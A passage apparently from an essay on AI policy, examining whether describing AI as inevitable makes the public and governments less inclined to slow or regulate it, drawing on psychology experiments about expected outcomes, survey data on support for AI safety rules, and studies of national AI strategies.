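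Financial pressure also makes a slowdown harder. Axios estimated in July that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. Governments can raise or lower this pressure, for example through purchasing and liability rules, but a president who slowed AI would risk a fall in share prices before he could show that he had prevented a disaster.

### Whether talk of inevitability changes minds

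Psychologists have found that people often come to like outcomes they expect. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable the more likely it seemed. People who supported neither party didn't show this effect, perhaps because they had less at stake.

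Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons found in 2012 that people's attitudes to a change depend on how certain it sounds. Their participants read that experts had recommended lower speed limits in cities. Those told the change would definitely happen liked it more than people told nothing about the government's plans, while those told it would probably happen, but might not, liked it less. In later field studies, Laurin found that attitudes also shifted once an expected change took effect. San Franciscans, for example, viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before.

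If people react to AI the same way, telling them that it is certain to replace them could make them accept it, while telling them that it probably will unless they act could make them resist. That would help explain why Barnett and colleagues and the campaigners against autonomous weapons both speak of an approaching inevitability but expect opposite reactions. But a government can enforce a speed limit from a known date, whereas forecasts about AI come from people who often have something to sell, and listeners may not believe them.

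None of these experiments was about AI or measured support for regulation. Surveys that ask about regulation suggest that the public still supports it. In one that Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project ran in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A survey that also asked whether AI was inevitable couldn't show that this belief weakens support for rules, because people's attitudes to AI may shape the belief. Those who want strict rules may insist that AI is avoidable, and those who welcome AI may find it easy to believe that nothing can stop it.

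Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment. They could randomly assign people to be told that advanced AI is certain, that it is likely, or that it depends on what governments decide, and then ask all of them about a particular law. Without such a study, the claim that talk of inevitability makes the public passive about AI is plausible but unproven.

Evidence about governments is weaker still. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany in a 2022 article. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and their own leadership as the answer. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such documents help bring about the future they describe, because governments fund them. The American government's AI plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, kept up the theme of competition.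 These documents show how governments justify their spending, but they can't show that the language caused it. A government that had decided to invest in AI for military or economic reasons would probably have described AI in much the same way.
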